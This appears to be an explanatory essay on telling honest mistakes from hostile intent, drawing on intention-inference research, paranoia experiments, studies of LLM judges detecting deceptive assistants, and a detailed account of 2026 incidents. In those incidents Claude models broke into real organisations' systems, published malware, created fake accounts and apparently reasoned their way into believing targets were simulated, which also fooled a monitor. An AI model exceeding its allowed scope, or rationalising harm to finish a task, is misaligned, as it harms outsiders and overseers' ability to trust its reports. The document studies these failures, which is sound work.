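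| Teammate | How often she picks B | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Careless helper | 38% | 62% |
| Helper with a bad habit | 70% | 30% |
| Helper with A and B reversed | 88% | 12% |
| Saboteur | 88% | 12% |

The careless helper stands out, but the helper with a false belief gets the same score as the saboteur.

An AI's errors can also be consistent because of how it was trained. Hägele and colleagues point out that part of the bias may come from a gap between what the developers wanted and what the training rewarded. An AI that has learned exactly what its training rewarded can then make the same mistake every time, like a cook whose manager told her to guard the pot. Inconsistent errors are slightly more informative, because they are evidence against a saboteur who takes every opportunity to do harm, but they don't rule out one who does harm only occasionally.

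### The damage done

An observer could instead judge a teammate by how much harm she does. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) needed a careful measure of this in *ROTATE*, which trains AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Their program keeps generating partners that the agent works with badly, so that the agent can learn from them. It scores each partner by *regret*, the gap between what the best possible colleague could achieve with that partner and what the agent achieves. If the program simply maximises regret from the start of the game, it tends to produce partners that wreck the game whenever the agent does something unexpected.

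Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in a five-round game with two cooperative moves and a third that ends the game at a loss to both players. Partners generated by maximising regret from the start chose the destructive move almost every time in over a third of the possible situations. The researchers then also required partners to remain competent, meaning that some colleague could still do well with them from every situation that came up in training. The new partners almost never chose the destructive move.

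This standard separates a partner with unfamiliar habits from one who makes the task impossible. A cook who always passes plates on the left may frustrate a colleague who expects them on the right, but someone who knew her habits could work with her well. If she stands in front of the only pot, nobody can finish an order, even if they know her habits.

The word "sabotage" suggests deliberate intent, which behaviour alone doesn't show, so Wang and colleagues define it as a property of the objective used in training. Their example is a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the session if a partner comes too close. It might have learned to stop because its training put safety first, or because its training rewarded it for making its partner fail. It blocks the kitchen in the same way in both cases. Wang and colleagues can tell the two apart by reading the training objective,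 which an observer in the kitchen can't see.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, combine damage with opportunity. They ask whether an autonomous car that hit a pedestrian was acting as if it meant to. For each moment before the crash, they calculate the highest and lowest probability of a collision that the car could have brought about, and where its actual behaviour fell between them:

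intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The method counts a high quotient as evidence of intent only if the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is also large. This protects a driver who could have done nothing to avoid the crash, but not the cook who is wrong about the soup. She could easily have let the order through, and if blocking the pot is the surest way to make it late, her quotient is 1, the same as a saboteur's. The method allows for an agent's uncertainty only by adjusting the thresholds.

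When the evidence is inconclusive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues run the car's program in similar scenarios and combine the results. They suggest, for example, asking what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. This scenario changes what the driver could have known, so the result is much closer to the evidence an observer needs to judge a motive.

### Correcting the belief and watching

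Behaviour caused by a false belief should stop once the belief is corrected, but hostile behaviour need not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to build a general definition of intention. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if she would be just as happy to do something else that guaranteed it. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if he knew the car would be destroyed anyway.

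Under this definition, intention depends on what the agent believes. In one example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

An observer can apply the definition by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes course. In CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been going there for the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

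An observer in the kitchen could test why the cook is blocking the pot by guaranteeing one of two outcomes. If she is blocking it to make the order late, she has no reason to continue once the order is certain to be late anyway. If she is blocking it to let the soup finish cooking, she has no reason to continue once she knows the soup is done. The second test is much easier, because the observer only has to lift the lid.

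In the two-action example, the observer who allowed for a mistaken helper was 16% sure she was hostile after three Bs. If he then corrects her belief, each further B multiplies the odds of hostility by 7.4. Three more Bs multiply the odds by about 400 and make him 98.7% sure.

The figure of 400 holds only if an honest partner understood the correction and believed it. She may not have heard it, or she may trust her recipe more than she trusts her colleague. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens if a mistaken partner might still hold her old belief.

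| Chance that a mistaken partner still holds her old belief | How much three further Bs favour a saboteur over a mistaken partner | Probability of hostility, starting from 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 403 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 1% | 80 to 1 | 94% |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 79% |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 66% |
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 29% |

More observations can't make up for a poor correction. If there is a 5% chance that she still holds her old belief, no number of Bs can favour hostility over an honest mistake by more than 20 to 1. The observer would do better to make sure she has understood. He can show her the soup instead of telling her about it, and ask what she thinks will happen if it stays on the heat. He can also see whether she serves herself a bowl, since she presumably doesn't want to eat it raw.

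Correcting a belief can change more than that belief. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of their definition of intention would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, since it stopped translating once the user already knew. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew its attention to what it was translating. Similarly, a colleague who lifts the lid to show the cook that the soup is ready also shows her that he has noticed her standing there.

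A good response is therefore less informative than a bad one, since a saboteur may move too. The observer still gains something, because the order goes out either way and the partner can't plausibly make the same mistake about that soup again.

Not every honest partner improves when corrected. The helper with a bad habit may know that A is better and still pick B 70% of the time. If she picks B three more times, those choices favour a saboteur over a helper with her habit by only 2 to 1, but an observer who had considered false beliefs as the only honest explanation would treat them as favouring hostility by 400 to 1. A short-sighted partner may accept a fact about the soup and still not think far enough ahead to use it.

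The test doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The policy they start from already includes how the cook would react to seeing the soup, and a well-meaning helper who gets everything backwards fits that reaction as well as a competent saboteur does. The test works because the observer assumes that an honest cook will act sensibly on what she has learned. That is a modest assumption about a colleague who has understood the observer and isn't acting out of habit, but a much stronger one about an AI system whose reasons for acting nobody fully understands.

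## Whether Claude's 2026 intrusions came from a false belief or a bad motive

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests. The models might have believed that the computers were part of a simulation, or they might have cared more about finishing the task than about whom they harmed. Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. Like the first cook, it had to infer both a belief and a goal from the same actions, though nobody ran a formal inverse planner on them.

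### The July explanation

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them real access. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, gained access to the systems of three organisations.

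On July 30, Anthropic said it had seen no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It attributed the intrusions mainly to a false belief that its prompt had created. It considered them closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment, though it accepted that the line between the two isn't sharp. On this account, the models were mistaken rather than hostile, to use the terms of the kitchen example.

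The same account contained evidence against this reading. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached correctly gave the year as 2026. Anthropic thought a human tester who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised the repository was real.

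Critics outside the company quickly objected that Anthropic had taken the models' written reasoning at face value. They suspected the models had talked themselves into believing whatever let them continue. They also pointed out that the three models had faced different situations, so the newest one wasn't necessarily safer just because it eventually stopped. They proposed replaying each attack with other models, inserting the thought that the target was real, and examining the models' internal activity. Anthropic's later assessment included all three tests.

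Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which followed on August 31, attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to *motivated reasoning*. Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion that suits one's goal instead of the one the evidence supports. The company still held the test set-up partly responsible, because the models were falsely told about their internet access, which gave them a reason to doubt that what they saw was real.

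On September 9, Anthropic published its full assessment and called the first problem "biased reasoning". It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also disclosed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and announced that METR, an independent evaluation group, would investigate all four with wide access to transcripts and staff.

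### Changing the evidence and replaying the attack

The revision relied mainly on cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, changing something in it, and letting the model continue from there many times. If a false belief caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have made the model attack less often.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from two early points, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to its plan. When the transcript was left unchanged, the model at the second point acted outside the test about 45% of the time, and about 11% of the time it wrote that its target might be real. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model raised that possibility 88% of the time but still acted outside the test about 45% of the time.

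This is far from what the July explanation would predict. Suppose that Mythos 5 went ahead only when it didn't mention that the target might be real. To produce the original 45%, it would have had to go ahead in about half of those cases. With the added evidence, it failed to mention the possibility in only 12% of the replays, so the rate should have fallen to about 6%.

Mythos 5 did behave differently when it was told outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet. After the researchers added a line saying so, it never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This applies the correct-the-belief test to a real case. A saboteur who wanted to harm outsiders would probably have carried on. The model was apparently trying to finish the exercise, and it would accept a considerable risk to strangers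 to do so.

The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

That comparison is less damning than it looks, because the copies had seen neither the prompt nor the rest of the session. An agent that believes it has no internet access, because it was told so, should interpret odd details in that light. But enough contrary evidence should eventually outweigh the prompt. If the prompt makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, ten independent clues that each favour reality by 2 to 1 bring the odds back to about even. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten clues,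 though many were related, and it never ran a systematic test.

Claude's answers to questions also changed in ways that the evidence can't explain. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of replays. Later in the session it almost never did, although there were more signs by then that the systems were real. It also acknowledged possible harm more often (27% against 13%) when the researchers framed the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

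Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions for which Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's output suggested that they were real. The tool's output can be made up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being dishonest.

One weakness of replaying a transcript is that the model starts in the middle of its own earlier misbehaviour, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the test and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The program that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would act this way elsewhere.

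In every harmful run, the model treated something as fake. In 76% of them this was the whole environment, and in the rest it accepted that the computers were real but described the people it met as bots or actors. The simulation can't show whether the model attacked only when it honestly thought nobody could get hurt or invented that belief whenever it wanted to attack, because both would produce the same runs. The model was also right that its surroundings were simulated.

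### Three models that kept going for different reasons

Only the unreleased research model had stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign. When the researchers replayed the moment it recognised a real company's name, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent chance to stop, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but either way the good behaviour it saw in July was partly luck.

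This model at least spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time. When they told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay once its assigned target had gone offline. So it had no particular wish to attack anyone, as long as it had an acceptable way to stop.

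Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but because the company's name matched the fictional target's, it assumed the company had agreed to take part. Evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, while evidence about permission did.

| What the researchers added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | How often it acted against the company |
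|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business that was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it reading only |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's actions followed its belief about whether it had permission much more closely than Mythos 5's actions followed its belief about whether its target was real. An observer who asked only whether Opus 4.7 knew its target was real would have judged it the most hostile of the three, because it knew and continued. The model did act carelessly, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

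The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. In the meantime, it broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic is less worried by this case, largely because the model repeatedly tried to stop, but it has also examined the case less closely.

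Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### When the goal shapes the belief

Formal models of false belief let an observer weigh pairs of beliefs and goals, but the honest mistakes they describe come from what an agent has or hasn't seen. In motivated reasoning, the belief also depends on the goal:

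P(belief | evidence, goal) ≠ P(belief | evidence)

Suppose a cook tastes soup that is undercooked. Most cooks would mistake it for done 10% of the time, but a cook who is desperate to go home would do so 50% of the time. Neither kind of cook wants to harm the diners, and both believe what they say. If one cook in five is desperate to go home, a single sincere mistake should raise an observer's probability that this cook is desperate from 20% to 56%, and a second should raise it to 86%. An observer who assumes that beliefs are independent of goals would leave it at 20%, even if he could read the cook's mind and confirm that she was sincere.

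One of Anthropic's exchanges with Mythos 5 shows what a convenient belief can do for an agent. Say that finishing the task is worth g to the agent, that harming a real company costs it h, and that it puts the probability that the company is real at p. Going ahead then makes sense only if

p × h < g

The researchers paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 for this probability. It answered 5%, so it could go ahead only if it counted the harm as less than 20 times as important as the task. They then asked why it was proceeding at all. It lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and added that its next step was harmless in itself. At 1%, even an agent that counted the harm as almost 100 times as important as the task could go ahead. The model had seen no new evidence between the two answers, but the second made its conduct look more considerate.

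When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Correcting a motivated belief may also leave the motive in place to produce another. When the research model saw only unmistakable evidence that its surroundings were real, it never attacked them, but it always began to look for other targets that might be simulated.

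Some of this could be habit. In one set of replays, Mythos 5 never stopped when it had no reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A goal that regained influence after the reminder would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to continue whatever it was already doing.

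The belief may have a more innocent origin in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model could learn to assume it is in one when unsure. Anthropic also found training tasks in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation, in about 0.025% of episodes. Anthropic hasn't identified a single root cause. A learned assumption would explain why the model thought it was in a simulation, but not why, in the replays, it acted outside the test just as often after writing that the target might be real.

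### When the internet access was deliberate

A separate incident did not involve the configuration error. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running its own security tests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

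UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes both Anthropic, which on October 23 called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", and the institute, which admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled it.

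The fake accounts are weaker evidence of a bad motive than they seem, because a model that believed the maintainer was a simulated character would still have to deceive that character to finish the task.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides more telling evidence from a simulated recreation of the test. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. If those answers reflect what it believed while acting, a false belief can't excuse the attacks. But Mythos 5 may have considered this harm only because it was asked, in which case the fault is closer to negligence. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar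 results in models from other companies.

Newer models behaved better here too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models realising they were being tested. If they did realise, their good behaviour is little evidence of their goals, since a saboteur would also behave well while being watched.

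### When the observer believes the explanation

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's monitoring results give a practical reason to do so. The company ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an automated monitor that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when the model's written reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the claim that everything was simulated made the actions seem permissible.

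Ignoring what a model writes would cause the opposite problem. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it, since its actions alone looked too much like an ordinary exercise. Without Opus 4.7's statements about permission, the researchers would have had less reason to test the belief that turned out to control its behaviour.

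## How people and language models judge ambiguous partners

An observer can falsely accuse a partner because he expected hostility before she did anything, or because he has the wrong model of how she acts. If his model is sound, a suspicious prior fades as he sees more of her actions. In the two-action example with β = 2, an observer who starts at even odds puts the probability of hostility at 1% after about three actions from a reliable helper. A wrong model can do lasting harm, as it does to the helper who has A and B reversed.

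The two faults can also combine. Suppose he starts at even odds and assumes β = 0.2, so he thinks actions reveal very little about intentions. The same reliable helper now needs about 30 actions to clear herself. A low β makes a trusting observer slower to accuse, but it also makes a suspicious one stay suspicious longer.

People who watched agents in mazes allowed for poor planning, but they had nothing to lose from the agents' mistakes. Experiments on paranoia have measured both faults in people who had a little money at stake.

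### Greed or spite

In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020) had people play an online game in which a partner could take either half or all of their 10 pence. Taking everything is ambiguous, because a greedy partner and a spiteful one would both do it. Each player had six rounds with each of three partners. One partner always took half, one took everything about half the time, and one always took everything. After each round, the player rated from 1 to 100 how much the partner had wanted to earn more, and how much they had wanted to reduce the player's bonus.

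At least a week earlier, the players had filled in a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts. Those with higher scores rated all three partners higher for harmful intent, but not for self-interest. They also gave their high ratings in earlier rounds. Across all players in the first of two experiments, ratings for harmful intent averaged 54 for the partner who always took everything and 24 for the one who always took half.

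The ratings show who was more suspicious, but not whose judgments were wrong, because nobody established what the partners had wanted. Like the viewers in *Help or Hinder*, the players had no way to report that a partner had made a mistake.

Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, looked for the source of the suspicion by fitting a Bayesian model to the ratings of 1,754 players over all 18 rounds. The model represents a player's belief as a probability for each combination of nine levels of harmful intent and nine levels of self-interest. After each round, it updates them:

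new belief ∝ P(what the partner did | harmful intent, self-interest) × old belief

Six numbers describe each player:

- how much harmful intent she expects from a new partner, and how unsure she is about it
- how much self-interest she expects, and how unsure she is about that
- her *policy uncertainty*, uΠ, which is how loosely she thinks a partner's actions follow from the partner's intentions
- how much she carries over from one partner to the next

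The model starts with a fixed set of probabilities for how much each kind of partner will leave. It raises them to the power 1/uΠ, where uΠ is the player's policy uncertainty, and rescales them to sum to 1. Doing the same to the probabilities in the Boltzmann formula would divide β by uΠ, so a player with high policy uncertainty resembles the observer who assumes β = 0.2.

More paranoid players had higher policy uncertainty. They were also slightly less sure what to expect from a new partner, but carried over about as much from one partner to the next as other players did. When the researchers analysed all six numbers together, paranoia was associated with only two, policy uncertainty and the amount of harm a player expected. A player high in both expects more harm and treats decent behaviour as weak evidence against it. But in the earlier experiments, when a partner kept taking only half,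 more paranoid players lowered their ratings of harmful intent further than others did.

### When the partner changes

Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022), in *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, gave each of 693 people a single partner for 20 rounds. The partner was mostly fair for the first ten rounds and mostly unfair for the last ten, or the reverse. More paranoid players again gave higher ratings for harmful intent, and these ratings changed less when the partner's behaviour changed.

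| What the model estimates for each player | Higher in more paranoid players, 2020 | Higher in more paranoid players, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent expected | Yes, allowing for the other estimates | Yes |
| Uncertainty about harmful intent | Slightly | No |
| Self-interest expected | No | No |
| Uncertainty about self-interest | Slightly | No |
| Policy uncertainty | Yes | Yes |

In the 2022 model, players could also explain a change in a partner's behaviour by revising their judgement of either his self-interest or his malice. More paranoid players relied more on self-interest. If a partner became generous, they tended to conclude that he was less greedy than they had thought and to leave their opinion of his malice largely unchanged, so good behaviour did little to clear him of malice.

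These correlations don't show what causes what. Expecting harm may make people paranoid, paranoia may make them expect harm, or a history of bad treatment may lead to both. In that last case, the expectation might be accurate for the people they usually deal with. Barnby and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and general cognitive ability, but did not try to change anyone's expectations to see whether paranoia followed. They present their model as a source of predictions for experiments that could test causes.

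Barnby and colleagues also could not tell from their estimates of policy uncertainty whether a player thought her partner was erratic or gave erratic ratings herself. In 2022, the same participants played a card game with no partner, and the more paranoid ones chose more randomly. They may have been more uncertain about the world in general, as the researchers suggest, or they may simply have answered less consistently. But erratic ratings alone can't explain why more paranoid participants gave both partners higher ratings. Such ratings would pull averages towards the middle of the scale, which could raise the fair partner's rating of 24 but not the unfair partner's 54.

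The links were also weak. The participants in both studies had reported no mental illness, so the results may not hold for people with persecutory delusions.

### Language models that assume good will

Language models can make the opposite mistake. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students each answer 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the players saw the assistant's answer, discussed it and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was helpful and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the last fifteen, it chose when to lie to do the most damage. When it lied, it sided with the team's most accurate player if that player was wrong.

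The players trusted the assistant less as its failures mounted, but by then it had done much of its damage. They did not learn to trust their best player more or their worst player less. Language models that divided the points using the same records did about as well as the students. The attack also lowered the models' scores, even though their instructions warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

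*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used the records of these games to test whether language models could tell when the assistant was hostile. The models read the players' chat, everyone's answers and the division of points. The assistant was hostile in half of the longer samples, so guessing would score 50%.

| Rounds in each sample | Model | Accuracy |
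|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 mini, without written reasoning | 50.0% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% |

Three of the four models did better when the researchers withheld the difficulty of the questions and the division of points from the ten-round samples, but o3 did worse.

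When judging single rounds, every model without fine-tuning called the assistant harmless every time. Musaffar and colleagues call this a "benign bias" and compare it to the tendency of language models to agree too readily with people. It could also be a reasonable prior. The assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 rounds in its hostile phase, or 69%. If an attack means a wrong answer, the hostile assistant is only 2.8 times as likely to give one as the helpful assistant, which is wrong 25% of the time. A judge who starts with a 1% probability of hostility should therefore raise it to only 2.7% after seeing one wrong answer. But 42% of all rounds in these games were hostile, and a judge who always assumed good intentions missed all of them.

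The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 50 single rounds, half of them hostile. Its recall rose to 100%, so it caught every hostile round in the test, but it also flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. All of these models are from OpenAI, and newer models have since surpassed them.

### What the judge could see

Musaffar and colleagues write that the judge never saw the correct answers, but the prompt they print lists the correct option for each round, and so does their description of the data. If the judge did see the correct answers, the test was much easier than they suggest.

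A simple rule, flagging the assistant whenever its answer is wrong, would then have done about as well as the fine-tuned model. If the hostile rounds are the ones in which the assistant chose a wrong answer, this rule catches all of them. It also flags the helpful assistant's honest mistakes, which would number about 62 in the 250 helpful rounds. There were 365 harmless rounds in all, because the assistant also gave some correct answers in its hostile phase. The rule's false positive rate would therefore be about 17%, close to the reported 17.8%.

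This doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model had learned the rule. If it had, though, it was treating every honest mistake as sabotage.

The test also compared a helpful assistant with a hostile one but left out the kind that is hardest to judge, a well-meaning assistant whose false belief leads it to make the same harmful mistake repeatedly. The helpful assistant did make mistakes, but the researchers set only its overall accuracy, so its errors were random. The prompt also told the judge to expect more mistakes on harder questions, which gave the judge an innocent explanation for those errors. An assistant with a consistent false belief would have better tested whether the judge could recognize an honest mistake.

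### When most teammates are honest

At the error rates measured in these games, most accusations would be false in a workplace where sabotage is rare. If 1% of teammates were hostile and the fine-tuned model judged 1,000 teammates once each, it would flag all 10 saboteurs but also 176 of the 990 honest teammates. Only 10 of its 186 accusations, or about 5%, would be correct.

| Share of teammates who are hostile | Share of accusations that are correct |
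|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 42%, as in the trivia rounds | 80% |

If 1% of teammates are hostile, a judge that catches all of them must wrongly accuse no more than about 1% of the helpful ones for even half of its accusations to be correct. The results on the longer samples give no reason to expect an error rate anywhere near that low. If o3 was right about 82% of the time for both helpful and hostile assistants, only about 4% of its accusations would be correct at that 1% base rate.

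Musaffar and colleagues reduce false alarms by waiting until the judge has flagged three rounds, and report an accuracy of about 78%. But with a fixed count, the risk to an honest teammate grows the longer she stays. If each round has an independent 17.8% chance of a false flag, she has a 26% chance of collecting three flags in 10 rounds and an 85% chance in 25. A rule based on how often she is flagged would be fairer, though it would still need to allow for repeated mistakes.

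A suspicious judge can still be useful if its flags only lead to quiet checks of people's work, which do little harm even if 19 out of 20 flags are wrong. But if flagged people are sent home, the judge in the example sends home nearly 18 honest people for every saboteur.

### The cost of looking for a culprit

Accusations can hurt a team even if nobody is removed from it. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using a four-player version of Overcooked with agents run by GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model. In some games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave in about 30% of the relevant steps. It might promise one thing and do another, take over its colleagues' jobs, or leave ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

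The honest agents had one of two instructions. The weaker one told them to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate about them. The stronger one also told them to identify who was causing the problem and tell that agent what to do.

| Fourth agent | Soups served, weaker instruction | Soups served, stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks its promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
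| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Looking for a culprit helped most against the agent that misplaced ingredients, whose damage appeared several steps later and was hard to trace. But when everyone was honest, the team lost three soups out of eight by doing so. In the chat logs, agents appeared to mistake normal variation in a busy kitchen for a teammate's failure. Each accusation then interrupted both the accuser and the accused, often over a problem that would have solved itself.

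By these figures, the stronger instruction is worth using only if at least 59% of teams contain the agent that misplaces ingredients. Even this may overstate its benefit, because Heo and colleagues elsewhere report an average of 4.7 soups for the same agent and the weaker instruction in a larger set of games. That average would leave the stronger instruction with almost no benefit.

Naming the culprit wasn't enough. When an agent misplaced ingredients, the teams named it in 97% of games, but in only 31% did any single message both name it and describe what had gone wrong. That figure was 61% in games with an agent that broke its promises, and performance recovered more clearly after that agent was discovered. If someone says "the tomatoes are already in the pot" rather than "it's your fault," a confused agent knows what to correct and its teammates know what to work around.

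### How one accident starts a feud

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can retaliate, whereas the accused agent in the kitchen game doesn't set out to punish its accusers. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the noisy version, each move has a small chance of turning into its opposite, and neither player can tell when this has happened.

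Tit-for-tat is a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it, one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects in reply |
| 4 | Defects in reply | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects in reply |

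The pattern continues until another accident, which may restore cooperation or lead both players to defect in every round. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare accidents are. Although neither player ever means to defect first, they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

The players may also disagree about who is to blame. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) gives an example in which one player tries to cooperate while the other defects, but an accident changes the first player's move to a defection. The first player thinks she cooperated and the other took advantage of her, while the other sees that they both defected.

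Retaliating only after two defections in a row reduces retaliation against accidents but doesn't eliminate it. In a game of 200 rounds with 10% noise, there is an 84% chance that accidents will affect two consecutive rounds at least once. Other players can also exploit this strategy by defecting every other round.

Au and Nau's strategy bases its forgiveness on the partner's record:

1. It keeps a separate rule for what the partner does after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. At first, it assumes that she plays tit-for-tat.
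2. If she responds to the same outcome in the same way several times running, it treats that response as a firm rule.
3. If she then breaks the rule, it counts a violation but continues to act as if the rule still holds. If she follows the rule the next time the same situation arises, the count returns to zero.
4. If the count passes a threshold, it concludes that her behaviour has really changed, and starts learning new rules. The best-performing version used a threshold of 4.

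The strategy uses these rules to look ahead and choose the move with the highest expected score. A player who waits for more evidence loses a few points if the partner really has turned hostile, but Au and Nau considered this worthwhile because cooperation is hard to restore once both players are defecting.

They entered nine versions in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and 10% noise. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The two programs ahead of it each had 19 helpers that lowered their own scores to raise its score. The table compares the best version with tit-for-tat and with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The last two columns cover games against programs that weren't part of such a team.

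| Strategy | Place | Average score | Rounds in which both cooperated | Rounds in which it cooperated and the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Au and Nau's best version | 3rd | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30th | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33rd | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

Their strategy cooperated about as often as the more forgiving rival and lost fewer rounds to defectors. It scored only 5% higher than tit-for-tat, but many of its opponents were hostile no matter what it did.

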